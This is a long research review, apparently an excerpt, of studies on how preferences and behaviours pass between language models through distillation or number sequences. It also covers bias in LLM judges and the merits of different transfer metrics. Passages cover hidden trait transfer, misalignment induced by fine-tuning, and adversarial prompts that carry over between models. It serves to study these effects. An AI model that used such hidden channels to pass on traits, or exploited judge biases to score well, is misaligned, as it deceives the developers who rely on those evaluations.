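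Each of these sets came from a single pretraining run, so the formula has not been shown to hold between families. The example with A and B is also unusual in practice. In 70 of 72 comparisons between Pythia versions with the same teachers and numbers, the student built from the teacher's own model stayed ahead at every stage of training. In the other two, a student built from a different model overtook it late in training, partly because the same-model student was losing the preference it had acquired. The same-model student came out ahead in all 15 OLMo comparisons.

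### Learning from probabilities

Transfer between different models was much stronger when students trained on a teacher's probabilities instead of the numbers it wrote. The bear experiment described earlier used this setup, in which the student writes the text itself. The controls were also more closely matched than in the number experiments, because Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the control teachers on similar documents that did not mention animals.

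Of 30 pairs of different models tested with a preference for bears, 26 showed an average gain of at least 2 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. In the four exceptions, a teacher with at least a billion parameters taught Pythia-160M. Most pairs were Pythia models of different sizes, but four paired a Pythia model with a one-billion-parameter OLMo model trained by AMD, and all four showed transfer. When the AMD model taught Pythia-410M or Pythia-1B, the student ended up about 30 points above a student whose teacher shared its base model. This is the best evidence that a teacher from another family can have a large effect, and it contradicts the idea that choosing such a teacher makes transfer negligible.

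However, the signal the student receives in this setup is less hidden. The text never mentions bears, because the researchers screened out continuations that did, but the teacher still gives a probability for the word "bear" at every position, and the student is trained to match it. The researchers tested how much this mattered by training only on the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removing 43 spellings of animal names from them. Transfer then fell sharply when Pythia-160M taught a copy of itself, though some remained, and almost none remained when it taught Pythia-410M.

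Cross-model transfer in that test therefore depended mainly on the animal names. A different model can easily learn from those, since the word "bear" has much the same meaning in any model trained on English text. Without the names, the remaining transfer was much clearer between copies of one model, as Cloud and colleagues would predict. The test covered only Pythia models, so it does not show whether the large gains from the AMD model also depended on the animal names. Developers do train students on probabilities, though, and it matters little to them whether an unwanted trait passes through animal names or something more obscure.

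### Number sequences between larger models

The Pythia and OLMo models are far smaller than commercial systems, and none of those in the number experiments had been trained as a chat assistant. Feng and colleagues tested transfer between two chat models from different developers. They prompted Qwen2.5-7B to love cats, had it write a million number sequences, and trained a Qwen student and a Llama-3.1-8B student on them. The Llama student named cats in none of 1,000 answers before training and in a few percent afterwards. The Qwen student named them in 57% to 80%, depending on the LoRA settings.

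Each setting had one seed, but the researchers saw the same gap when they trained two seeds per student on 200,000 of the sequences. Chance in the sampled answers can't explain a rise from 0 in 1,000 to a few percent. The experiment lacks a control Llama student trained on a million sequences from a Qwen model with no preference. Cats are a common favourite, and long training on numbers might make Llama more likely to name them whatever the teacher preferred.

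If the effect is real, Cloud and colleagues may have missed it because they trained each student on only 10,000 sequences, a hundredth as many. In Feng and colleagues' same-model experiments, whether a preference transferred at all could depend on the number of different examples or on the training settings. Cloud and colleagues had found that preferences for kangaroos and leopards did not transfer between copies of Qwen2.5-7B. With the smallest LoRA adapter and a tuned learning rate, Feng and colleagues got the kangaroo preference to transfer with both seeds they tried, though the leopard preference still did not transfer reliably. However, results from a search for the settings that give the most transfer are weak evidence of what an ordinary training run would do.

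*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, by Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, reports a few more cases of transfer between Gemma and Qwen. Feng and colleagues describe these as some transfer through numbers, and Tang and colleagues call them modest. Other results from the same study cast doubt on whether the two families encode a preference in a similar way. Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer depends on the roughly 5% to 18% of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have continued the sequence differently. Training on only these tokens still transferred the preference, while training on only the others transferred little or nothing.

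They then mixed sequences from a Qwen teacher and a Gemma teacher that had the same preference. Mixing usually weakened or removed the effect. If either model could learn the preference from both teachers' numbers, the mixture should have worked about as well as data from one teacher. The effect may have been weaker partly because the student saw fewer sequences from its own model, but the result is easier to explain if most of the signal is specific to each model and only a little is common to both.

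### Ordinary text

Ordinary sentences can carry meaning that many models would recognise, so one would expect them to transfer preferences between families more easily than numbers do. Researchers tested this in November 2025 with text from a Gemma 3 12B model that favoured one of five targets: Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Joseph Stalin or Ronald Reagan. They trained four student models on the text: another copy of Gemma 3 12B, the smaller Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 14B and OLMo 2 13B. They then asked each student for its favourite religion, place or leader and counted how often it named the target.

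For every target, the rate was near zero at the start of training and consistently above zero by step 300. It was not significantly lower when the student came from a different family. In the number experiments, by contrast, changing the student's model usually removes most of the effect.

The researchers at first compared each student only with its own score before training. A reader pointed out that fine-tuning on almost any answers might make a chat model less reluctant to state a preference. It would then name all kinds of favourites more often, including the five targets, regardless of what the teacher liked. The researchers then trained more students on clean data. These students did not acquire the preferences, and their scores were close to those of models without the extra training. This makes it much more likely that the teacher's liking caused the original rise in scores.

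The mention rate also probably understates how much the text changed the students, because the researchers didn't count near misses. Students trained on the Stalin data often named Lenin, students trained on the United Kingdom data sometimes preferred Ireland, and some answers praised "the concrete jungle" without naming New York. Including near misses would be reasonable only if the researchers decided in advance which answers to accept and counted the same answers from the control students.

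A student whose near miss is Lenin instead of Stalin has probably picked up a theme from the text, because there is no particular reason to expect an arbitrary pattern that encoded Stalin to produce Lenin. Models of any family could learn such a theme. It is therefore disputed whether this counts as subliminal learning, but the result is good evidence that a preference can pass between families through text that does not name it.

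## The view that apparent transfer is often produced by the evaluation

Preferences still transferred through Gemma's text when a control was added. Other reported transfers have shrunk or vanished under a better evaluation, and sceptics suspect that many unchecked ones would too. Apparent transfer can result from a missing control, a badly placed threshold, or raters rewarding something other than what the source model was supposed to pass on.

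### Imitating ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results came close to ChatGPT itself. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. If these claims were right, anyone could cheaply copy the abilities of a commercial model. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own imitation models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online.

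About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best imitation answers as equal or better. But the workers were not experts, so an answer could be rated highly for sounding right. When asked about a machine-learning method, one imitation model gave an overview and a tidy list of differences, as ChatGPT did, but its answer was completely wrong.

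The researchers then used tests with known answers. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, ChatGPT scored 31. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 17 before imitation training and 10 after, and the larger LLaMA's score fell from 20 to 15. The imitation models did not improve on any benchmark, including the coding test, and adding more imitation data did not help.

The imitation models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Replacing the crowd workers with GPT-4 would not have exposed the problem, because its ratings followed the same trends as theirs.

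Style also affects scores on the corrected test. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match with a reference answer, so a model trained to reply in full sentences can lose marks on questions it still answers correctly. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the declines to a conflict between conversational training data and the benchmarks. The fall from 17 to 10 may therefore overstate how much knowledge the model lost, though it isn't evidence that the model gained any.

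There was still some transfer. Training on about 6,000 ChatGPT question-and-answer pairs written to resemble Natural Questions raised the larger LLaMA's score from 20 to 27, closing 7 of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT. Part of that gain may come from learning to answer in a few words. The models trained on general conversations also produced less toxic text than the original LLaMA, and learned to decline questionable requests much as ChatGPT does. This result is disappointing for anyone who wants to copy ChatGPT's knowledge, but it is some evidence that safety habits pass between models. However, it is only a before-and-after comparison, and training on any polite conversation might have reduced toxicity.

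Later distillation experiments have weakened the conclusion that students pick up style but not skill. Dubiński and colleagues found gains over matched controls in letter counting, as did Zhang and colleagues in programming, where a confident tone could not have helped. However, the letter-counting skill passed only between copies of one model, whereas the early imitation work used ChatGPT and LLaMA, which were unrelated and far apart in ability. The later results therefore show that distillation can transfer a skill, but not that the early imitation models had acquired ChatGPT's skills.

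### Judges related to the teacher

Since then, language models have replaced most human raters, which creates a new problem when the judge is related to the teacher. Suppose a developer uses GPT-4o to write training data for a student and then to judge the student's answers. The student will have picked up some of GPT-4o's habits, and the judge may give higher scores for them whether or not they improve the answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this bias in *Preference Leakage*.

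Researchers gave the same 30,000 prompts to three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and fine-tuned a separate student on each teacher's answers. They did this with both Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B as the student, using base models that had not already been tuned on another assistant's answers. They then paired the students and had the teachers judge which one answered better on two standard benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

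The Mistral student of GPT-4o beat the Mistral student of Gemini in 55.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge, but in only 36.8% when Gemini was the judge. Both judges compared answers from the same two students, so the difference must come from the judges. A developer who used only one of these judges would conclude that the model used as the judge was also the better teacher.

The researchers combine the two win rates into a preference leakage score. Let *p* be a student's win rate under its own teacher, *q* its win rate under the other teacher, and *a* the average of the two. If there are no ties, their formula simplifies to

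*score = (p − q) / 4a(1 − a)*

In the example, *p − q* is 18.3 percentage points and the score is 18.4%. The two are nearly equal because the students were closely matched. If one student won 90% of the time on average, the same disagreement between judges would give a score almost three times as large, so scores from unevenly matched pairs are not directly comparable with this one.

How much a related judge distorts a result evidently depends on the judge. Averaged over both sets of questions, the score was between 16.4% and 27.9% for every pair that included Gemini. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students. Li, Sun and colleagues describe the problem as widespread, but these numbers would look much the same if Gemini were the only strongly biased judge of the three. When three people judged 100 of the questions, their verdicts also suggested that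 Gemini had the largest bias and Llama the smallest.

The bias also depends on how closely the judge and the teacher are related. The table below shows the scores for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation between judge and teacher | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's answers, same prompts reused | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
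| Teacher trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same developer, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same developer, older series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a first Mistral student learned from GPT-4o or Gemini and then wrote the training data for a second one. The original model's habits remained almost intact after this extra step, so checking only a student's immediate teacher can miss the bias. The last row is harder to interpret because its judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were older and weaker. A judge whose verdicts are partly random pushes every win rate towards 50%, which lowers the score even if the judge is biased.

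The judges seem to have rewarded mostly superficial features. The researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove distinctive style, formatting or wording, one at a time, while keeping the meaning. For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing the style lowered the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, the score fell less, from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics questions, showed the least bias.

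A small classifier trained to tell the three teachers' students apart was right 82.4% of the time, against 33% for guessing, so each teacher had passed something recognisable to its student. It is a mistake, though, to treat a high score from a related judge as evidence that the teacher's quality passed along with its style. The crowd workers made essentially the same mistake with ChatGPT.

This bias can't explain why a student names owls more often, because counting the word "owl" requires no judge. It matters more when a judge rates how helpful, harmful or "evil" a reply is. Even then, a matched control like the one König and colleagues used should cancel much of it, because both students share the style that the judge rates highly.

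### Whether the bias of judges is itself an artefact

Claims about biased judges need the same checks as claims about transfer. The usual test for a judge's bias towards its own model family is whether it prefers that family's answers to other families' answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show that this test mainly measures which family writes the best answers. They had Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models judge each other's answers to 194 prompts, with no model judging its own.

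The usual calculation put Qwen's bias towards its own family at 16 points and Yi's at slightly below zero. But the other judges also favoured Qwen's answers, and they tended to choose against Yi's. To separate bias from answer quality, the researchers held the answers fixed and changed the judge. Counting ties as half a win, Qwen's answers won 62.0% of comparisons under the Qwen judge and 54.4% under the others, while Yi's won 49.7% under the Yi judge and 42.1% under the others. The bias was 7.6 points in both cases, which is about half the usual estimate for Qwen and above the usual estimate for Yi. The preference leakage score avoids this error because it compares two judges on the same pair of students.

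All four families still showed some bias after the correction, averaging 6.7 points. Adjusting for human raters' preferences did not reduce it, although two raters agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons, so this check could have missed small differences in quality. Familiarity may explain part of the bias. The judges assigned roughly twice as high a probability to each token of text from their own family, and adjusting for how predictable the answers were cut the estimated effect by 61%. Distillation trains a student to write text to which its teacher would assign a high probability, so the same mechanism could produce preference leakage, though Awuni and colleagues did not test distilled students.

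They also found a simpler and much larger source of error. When they swapped the order in which a judge saw two answers, it chose a different winner in 55.4% of cases. An experiment that always presented the student's answer first could easily show an improvement unrelated to the student's training.

The evidence that judges favour their own answers has held up less well. Earlier studies took questions that a judge had answered incorrectly and counted how often it preferred its own answer to a correct one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge that can't solve a problem will often pick the wrong answer whichever model wrote it. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, measured how often the judge chose that one, and subtracted this rate from the original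 rate.

In a reading-comprehension test, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers a 30% chance of being the better one and other models' wrong answers about 36%, so the 30% figure alone would wrongly suggest a bias toward its own answers. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the model's uncertainty about which answer is better. After they corrected for this, about half of the findings were no longer statistically significant. A real preference remained in some cases. On AlpacaEval, Gemma 2 9B's measured bias fell from 43.5% to 22.9%, which is still large.

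Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had already found that when strong models prefer their own answers, those answers are usually better, and that harmful bias remains mainly on questions the judge gets wrong. They also reported that the bias shrinks when the judge reasons at length before giving its verdict. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of this reduction once they subtracted their baseline.

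None of this refutes preference leakage, because judging a student's answers is different from judging one's own. The judges in the leakage study could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so they could favour an answer without knowing who had written it. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), a small direct follow-up, did not detect the bias. The researchers trained two student models to coach dental hygiene students, using text written by Claude Sonnet 5, and had five models score their answers. If the Claude judge favoured text learned from Claude, its scores should have risen relative to the GPT judge's as the student models trained on more of this text. They did not do so consistently enough to meet the researchers' criterion for bias.

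This is weak evidence that the bias is absent. The judge was Claude Sonnet 5.5, not the model that wrote the data, and the leakage study found a much smaller effect when the judge and teacher were only related. Each student also produced only 200 answers at each of three amounts of training data, from a single training run. The project found a different problem with judges. Some of the Qwen student's answers ran on into repeated or unrelated text until they hit the length limit. Four judges gave these answers much lower relevance scores, but a Granite model gave them 0.979 out of 1, almost the same as the 0.992 it gave the other answers.

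### Using several judges

Adding more judges, a common remedy, helps less if the judges share an origin. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) describes a test that added misleading cues, such as an appeal to authority, to factual questions. With the authority cue, Qwen2.5-72B was right 66.5% of the time, and a second check by a Qwen model raised this only to 74.0%. A check by GPT-4o worked better for three of the four kinds of cue, but no single outside model was best against all of them, so choosing a judge from another developer is not enough. Choosing a more capable judge is not enough either, since *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that even strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet are highly susceptible to several kinds of bias.

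Agreement among judges can also be misleading. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that models often train on each other's outputs and keep traces of their teachers. Three judges that agree may therefore have inherited the same preference instead of reaching the same conclusion independently. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model family for judging and keeping it out of the systems under test, but notes that some bias may remain because different developers train on much of the same text. This circularity is hard to remove completely when testing claims about transfer, because if behaviour passes easily between models, judges will tend to share the habits of the models they judge.

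### A parallel from transfer between languages

An evaluation can be misleading even when its scores are accurate. Haj Ahmed and colleagues (ACL 2026) studied whether fine-tuning a model on Arabic also helps it with related languages. Scores rose in those languages, but they rose by as much in unrelated control languages. The improvement, though real, could not be due to anything that only related languages share with Arabic. A more likely cause is something general about the fine-tuning, such as practice at the task.

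The Arabic result is a warning for research on transfer between models, where researchers are just as tempted to test only the places where they expect an effect. Tang and colleagues guarded against this by checking other animals as well as dogs. In Syed's experiment, the random directions served the same purpose as the control languages. Claims that a single attack prompt works on almost any model have also weakened when researchers tested more models and scored the replies more strictly.

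### What a flawed evaluation leaves open

Those who believe in transfer can reply that a bad test is poor evidence both for and against it. Showing that crowd workers can't measure factual knowledge removes the evidence that imitation models acquired it, but does not show that imitation can't pass it on. Gudibande and colleagues needed separate tests to find out, and the results differed for broad and narrow imitation.

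Better evaluations also sometimes reveal effects that worse ones missed, so apparent transfer will not always shrink as methods improve. Yi's bias towards its own family appeared only after the correction, and Feng and colleagues found transfer in everyday answers that the usual favourite-animal question had not detected.

A correction can also remove too much. Roytburg and colleagues replace a judge's answer with one from another model, which may belong to the judge's own family. If the judge favours that family, as the results of Awuni and colleagues suggest, the baseline contains some of the same bias, and subtracting it understates the judge's bias. Similarly, in a study of whether a cautious or flattering tone passes between models, rewriting the student's answers to remove the teacher's style would be a mistake because it would remove the tone being studied.

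To show that transfer is absent or too small to matter, a researcher needs a test that would have detected it and a student that could have learned the behaviour. The letter-counting test was sensitive enough to detect a modest gain in Nemotron, but it is unknown whether Nemotron could have learned the skill this way from any teacher.

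## Which number to report

Researchers have to turn the raw scores from a sound test into a figure for how much transferred, and their choice of figure can decide which of two models looks more affected. Suppose a source model shows a behaviour in 90% of its replies. Model A shows it in 12% of replies in the control and 60% when treated, meaning after training on data from the source model. Model B shows it in 0.1% in the control and 2% when treated. Model A's results resemble those of the successful owl experiments between copies of one model, and model B's resemble the faint effects between unrelated models.

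In the formulas below, *c* is the control rate, *t* the treated rate and *s* the source's rate.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B | Larger for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in rates | *t − c* | 48 points | 1.9 points | A |
| Ratio of rates | *t / c* | 5 | 20 | B |
| Difference in log-odds | *ln[t/(1−t)] − ln[c/(1−c)]* | 2.4 | 3.0 | B |
| Gain in log-probability | average over questions of *ln t − ln c* | 1.6 | 3.0 | B |
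| Recovered gap | *(t − c) / (s − c)* | 0.62 | 0.02 | A |
| Share of source successes that recur | prompts where both models show the behaviour / prompts where the source does | 56% to 67% | 0% to 2% | A |

(The log-probability row assumes that every question has the same probability. The last row gives ranges because the rates alone don't show which prompts the two models have in common.)

The measures disagree because A and B start from different rates. When two treatments of the same model share a control and source, the difference, the ratio, the log-odds and the recovered gap all rise with *t*, so they must rank the treatments alike. The choice of measure matters when a researcher compares different models or behaviours, as in most claims about transfer between families. If a study publishes *c*, *t* and *s*, with the number of replies behind each, readers can calculate those four measures.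 The other two require results for each question.

### Differences, ratios and odds

The difference in rates is how many more replies out of every 100 show the behaviour because of the source. This is usually what matters to anyone deploying the model. Over a million replies, transfer adds 480,000 instances in model A and 19,000 in model B. But the starting rate limits how large the difference can be, so a model that already shows a behaviour in 95% of replies can't gain more than 5 percentage points, however strongly the source influences it.

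The ratio is better for judging whether a rare behaviour has spread at all, but rare behaviours have the control rates that are hardest to measure. If B's true control rate is 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 control replies will contain one instance on average. It will contain none about 37% of the time, which makes the ratio undefined. If it contains two, the estimated ratio falls from 20 to 10.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the researcher counts. Suppose the behaviour is complying with harmful requests, and it becomes 5 times as common in A and 20 times as common in B, so B ranks first. If the researcher counts refusals in the same replies instead, A ranks first, because refusals fall by a factor of 2.2 in A (from 88% to 40%) and by a factor of only 1.02 in B (from 99.9% to 98%).

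Log-odds avoid this problem, since reporting refusal instead of compliance changes only the sign. They also suit language models, which compute token probabilities from a score for each token. Adding a fixed amount to one score changes that token's log-odds by exactly that amount, whatever its probability was before. Two models whose score for "owl" rose by the same amount would therefore show the same change in log-odds, but different changes in percentage points if they started at different probabilities. For rates averaged over many questions, the match in log-odds is only approximate. However, log-odds magnify changes near 0% and 100%. Few users would notice a rise from 98% to 99.8%, but it changes the log-odds by 2.3, about as much as A's rise from 12% to 60%.

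Researchers who can read a model's probabilities directly often report the gain in log-probability. For each question, they take the logarithm of the ratio of the target answer's probability after training to its probability before, then average over the questions. The unit is the nat, and a gain of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7. This measure is as sensitive to small changes as the probabilities that Tang and colleagues used, but averaging logarithms gives a lot of weight to answers that remain rare. Suppose the target stays at 50% on one question and rises from 0.01% to 1% on another. The average gain is 2.3 nats, equivalent to a tenfold increase, while the average probability rises only from 25.0% to 25.5%.

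### The recovered gap

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the recovered gap to study whether a weak supervisor can bring out the abilities of a strong model. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. As a ceiling, they fine-tuned the larger model on correct answers instead. Then they calculated

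*performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)*

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, both from the GPT-4 family, the median fraction recovered across 22 language tasks was about 25%. Adding a training term that reinforced the student's own confident predictions raised it to nearly 80%. When the task was to predict which replies people prefer, using ChatGPT data, students usually recovered only about 10%. A fraction is convenient because the tasks differ in difficulty, which makes raw accuracies hard to compare.

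In this original form, however, the recovered gap measures how far a student goes beyond its supervisor, not how much transfers. Its zero point is the supervisor's own score, so a student that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would score zero even though everything had transferred. To measure transfer, a researcher has to replace the weak supervisor with the control, and the ceiling with the source or some other reference model.

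The original form can also make harmful training look helpful. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues found that some students of much weaker supervisors did worse than the same pretrained model with no fine-tuning. Such a student might still beat its supervisor, and so have a positive recovered gap, even though the training made it worse at chess.

Even in the form suited to transfer, the recovered fraction of the gap depends on the reference. Model A recovers 0.62 of the gap to the source's 90%. If A reaches only 65% when trained directly on the behaviour, and we use that as the reference, the fraction rises to 48/53, or 0.91. The 0.62 describes how closely A resembles the source, and the 0.91 describes how much A learned of what it could have learned.

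The biggest practical problem with the recovered gap is that its divisor, the ceiling score minus the weak model's score, can be small. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) gives an example using DeepSeek models and competition mathematics. On 500 test problems, the weak model scored 11.4%, the ceiling 19.6% and one student 21.2%, for a recovered gap of 119.5%. On a larger set of about 5,000 problems, the three scores were 9.34%, 20.12% and 19.96%, and the same student's recovered gap was 98.5%. The recovered gap was 21 points lower on the larger set, although the student's accuracy was only 1.2 points lower.

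The paper warns that such variation matters when the gap is small, though it concludes that the 500 problems are representative enough. It attributes the lower figures on the larger set to the weak model's lower score. For this student, that explains only a small part of the change. Replacing the weak model's 11.4% with 9.34% alone would give 116%, so most of the fall came from a lower student score and a higher ceiling. Chance could explain differences of this size. With 500 problems, a score near 20% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. When the gap is 8.2 points, an error that large changes the percentage of the gap recovered by more than 40 points, even if the other two scores are exactly right.

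A value above 100% means the student beat the ceiling, a model trained on correct answers, so the ceiling wasn't an upper limit. The value is negative when the student does worse than its weak supervisor, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports for 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption in image recognition. The worst case is a negative denominator, which occurs when the weak model outscores the ceiling. If the weak model scores 90%, the ceiling 89% and the student 88%, the formula gives 200% for the worst of the three models. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the measure as invalid in such cases and leaves the entries blank. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports that differences in recovered gap between weak supervisors gave no meaningful insight, and relies on plain accuracy instead.

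The figure also depends on when training stops. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping when the student scored best against the correct answers raised the recovered gap by 15 points compared with training to the end. They say explicitly that this is cheating, because a real supervisor would not have those answers. But a researcher who tries many settings and reports the best test result gets a similar boost without intending to.

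### Moving weight changes between models

The recovered gap works better when developers move weight changes from one model version to another, because there is an obvious reference. A developer wants to know how much of the benefit of fine-tuning the new version they can get without doing it:

*recovered gap = (new base with old change − new base) / (fine-tuned new version − new base)*

Lin and colleagues' scores for Llama 3.1 give a recovered gap of (83.3 − 36.4) / (80.5 − 36.4), or 1.06. Because the gap is so wide, an error of one point in the modified model's score would change the result by only about 0.02. The reference is the fine-tuned version 3.1, but the weight changes came from the fine-tuned version 3.0, so a value above 1 doesn't mean that more transferred than the source contained.

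Lin and colleagues also moved changes from version 3.1 back to 3.0, and between versions of OLMo and Tülu. The changes carried over abilities from several kinds of training, including reinforcement learning.

This kind of addition only makes sense if corresponding weights do similar jobs in both models. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where they don't, for example because a developer has retrained the underlying model. The neurons within a layer can be reordered without affecting the network's output, as long as their connections move with them, so two separately trained networks may have similar features in different places. Rinaldi and colleagues reorder the weight changes to match the new model before adding them, and report that fine-tuned knowledge then carries over on both image and text tasks without further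 training or data. Any of the rate measures works equally well for testing whether the reordering helps, because adding the changes with and without reordering involves the same base model and the same reference.

### Results for individual prompts

Researchers who study attacks usually want to know whether the same prompts work on two models, so they report what share of the prompts that succeeded on the source model also succeed on the receiving one. In *JevOut*, for example, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) added ordinary-looking background sentences to questions to make a model switch from the right answer to a particular wrong one. They found that additions written for one model also misled others.

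This share is hard to interpret without a comparison. If the source shows a behaviour on 900 of 1,000 prompts and model A on 600, between 500 and 600 of A's successes must be on prompts where the source also succeeded, so the share must lie between 56% and 67%. If the two models' successes were unrelated, the expected share would be 60%, A's overall rate. A share of 60% would therefore be no evidence that the same prompts work on both models. The researcher needs to compare the share with A's success rate on the 100 prompts where the source failed. To show that the source caused A's successes, the researcher also needs the control's share, which in this example lies between 2% and 13%.

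Looking at individual prompts can also reveal changes that an average conceals. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) considers attempts to undo the effect of test questions leaking into a model's training data. If the model is now too likely to answer half of the questions correctly and too unlikely, by the same amount, to answer the other half correctly, its average matches that of a clean model even though no question is back to normal. The paper recommends taking the absolute difference for each question before averaging. A study of transfer could do the same, because a student might name owls more often in response to some phrasings and less often in response to others. But absolute differences are never negative, so chance alone will make their average positive. A researcher would need to compare that average with the one between two control runs before concluding that anything had transferred.

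### Testing every trait on every student

All the measures so far follow one trait at a time, which leaves room for two mistakes. Fine-tuning itself can raise some animals' scores, and a researcher who tries many traits may be tempted to write up the ones that transferred. One researcher has proposed guarding against both by testing traits in batches. The first step is to choose *N* traits and drop any that don't change the teacher's behaviour, before looking at any student. The researcher then trains one student per remaining trait and tests every student on every trait. The result is a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each student and a column for each trait. A linear model splits each cell into parts:

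*gain(i, j) = overall average + row effect(i) + column effect(j) + γ [if i = j] + noise*

The row effect is how much student *i* gains on every trait, and the column effect is how much trait *j* rises in every student. The diagonal effect, *γ*, is the extra gain when a student is tested on its own teacher's trait.

Suppose the student of a dog-loving teacher gains 30 points on dogs and 10 on cats, while the student of a cat-loving teacher gains 25 on dogs and 15 on cats. The first student's results alone would suggest 30 points of transfer on dogs, but the second student gained nearly as much on dogs. In a complete table, *γ* is the average of the diagonal cells minus the average of the others, which here is 22.5 − 17.5, or 5 points. The untouched model's scores cancel out because each one is subtracted from a whole column. Fitting the linear model also gives an estimate of uncertainty, and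 it can be fitted with cells missing. This saves a lot of computing, because a complete table for *N* traits requires *N*² tests.

The researcher tried this on Pythia models with 410 million parameters. The three traits were tendencies to write about business, politics or entertainment. The training data consisted of 10,000 questions with two answers each. For each question, the researcher picked the answer whose probability rose more when the teacher was steered towards the trait, and trained the student to prefer it. A classifier then scored the students' writing for each topic. The diagonal effect was 0.149, with a 95% interval from 0.061 to 0.238, so the students moved towards their own teacher's topic in particular. Measuring the traits in the students' activations instead gave 0.284, with a much wider interval from 0.028 to 0.540. However, the narrower interval treats each scored text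 as a separate data point, so it covers chance variation in what the students wrote but not differences between training runs, and there were only three students.

In a second experiment, the researcher kept the entertainment trait and varied the pretraining seed, using five teachers and five students. The diagonal cells, where teacher and student shared a seed, did not dominate, so the experiment did not show that shared origin helps. Transfer happened mainly among two of the five seeds, including from one to the other, and the teacher with one of these two seeds produced the best training data for all the students.

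With this pattern, the linear model can also show a same-seed advantage that doesn't exist. If two seeds teach and learn equally well, with a transfer of 1 in all four of their pairings and 0 everywhere else, the diagonal cells average 0.4 and the others 0.1. *γ* is then 0.3, although sharing a seed made no difference. This happens because the model adds row and column effects, whereas the abilities to teach and to learn seem to multiply, as Tang and colleagues found for Pythia checkpoints. In the real experiment, the fitted diagonal effect was positive early in training and then faded. Since the model can produce a positive effect without any same-seed advantage, it would be a mistake to treat the early value as evidence of one.

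The same arithmetic applies to other studies' results. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned models on advice that is reasonable in its own setting, such as preserving the raw recordings from a wildlife survey. They then tested whether the models gave similar advice where it would be wrong, such as about recordings from people's homes. The tests covered three domains, which were gender equality, privacy and physical safety. In Llama-3.2-3B, the rate of misaligned answers averaged 35.4% when the training and test domains matched and 11.8% when they didn't, which gives a diagonal effect of 23.6 points.

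The physical-safety test shows why the unmatched cells are useful. Training on physical-safety data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 25.8% to 31.4%, an increase of 5.6 points. Training on the other two domains lowered it to 20.9% and 18.2%. Compared with those models, the effect of the physical-safety data is 10.5 and 13.2 points, about twice as large.

### When a related trait gains more

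Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, extended this approach to 30 traits at a time, using gains in log-probability. As in the owl experiment, they gave each teacher its preference with a prompt and trained a student from the same checkpoint on number sequences or other unrelated output. Each cell of their trait-transfer matrix is

*gain(z, z′) = average over questions of ln [ p_after(z′) / p_before(z′) ]*

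where *z* is the teacher's trait and *z′* is any of the 30 possible answers. They repeated this for cities, animals and colours across five models and several kinds of training data, for a total of 900 teachers.

In 678 of the 900 cases, or 75%, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, the student of an emerald-loving teacher could gain more on green than on emerald. The teacher's trait gained the most in the other 25% of cases. With 30 traits to compare, that would happen only about 3% of the time if the gains had nothing to do with the teacher. Many of the 678 gaps were also small, and only 418 were larger than one nat.

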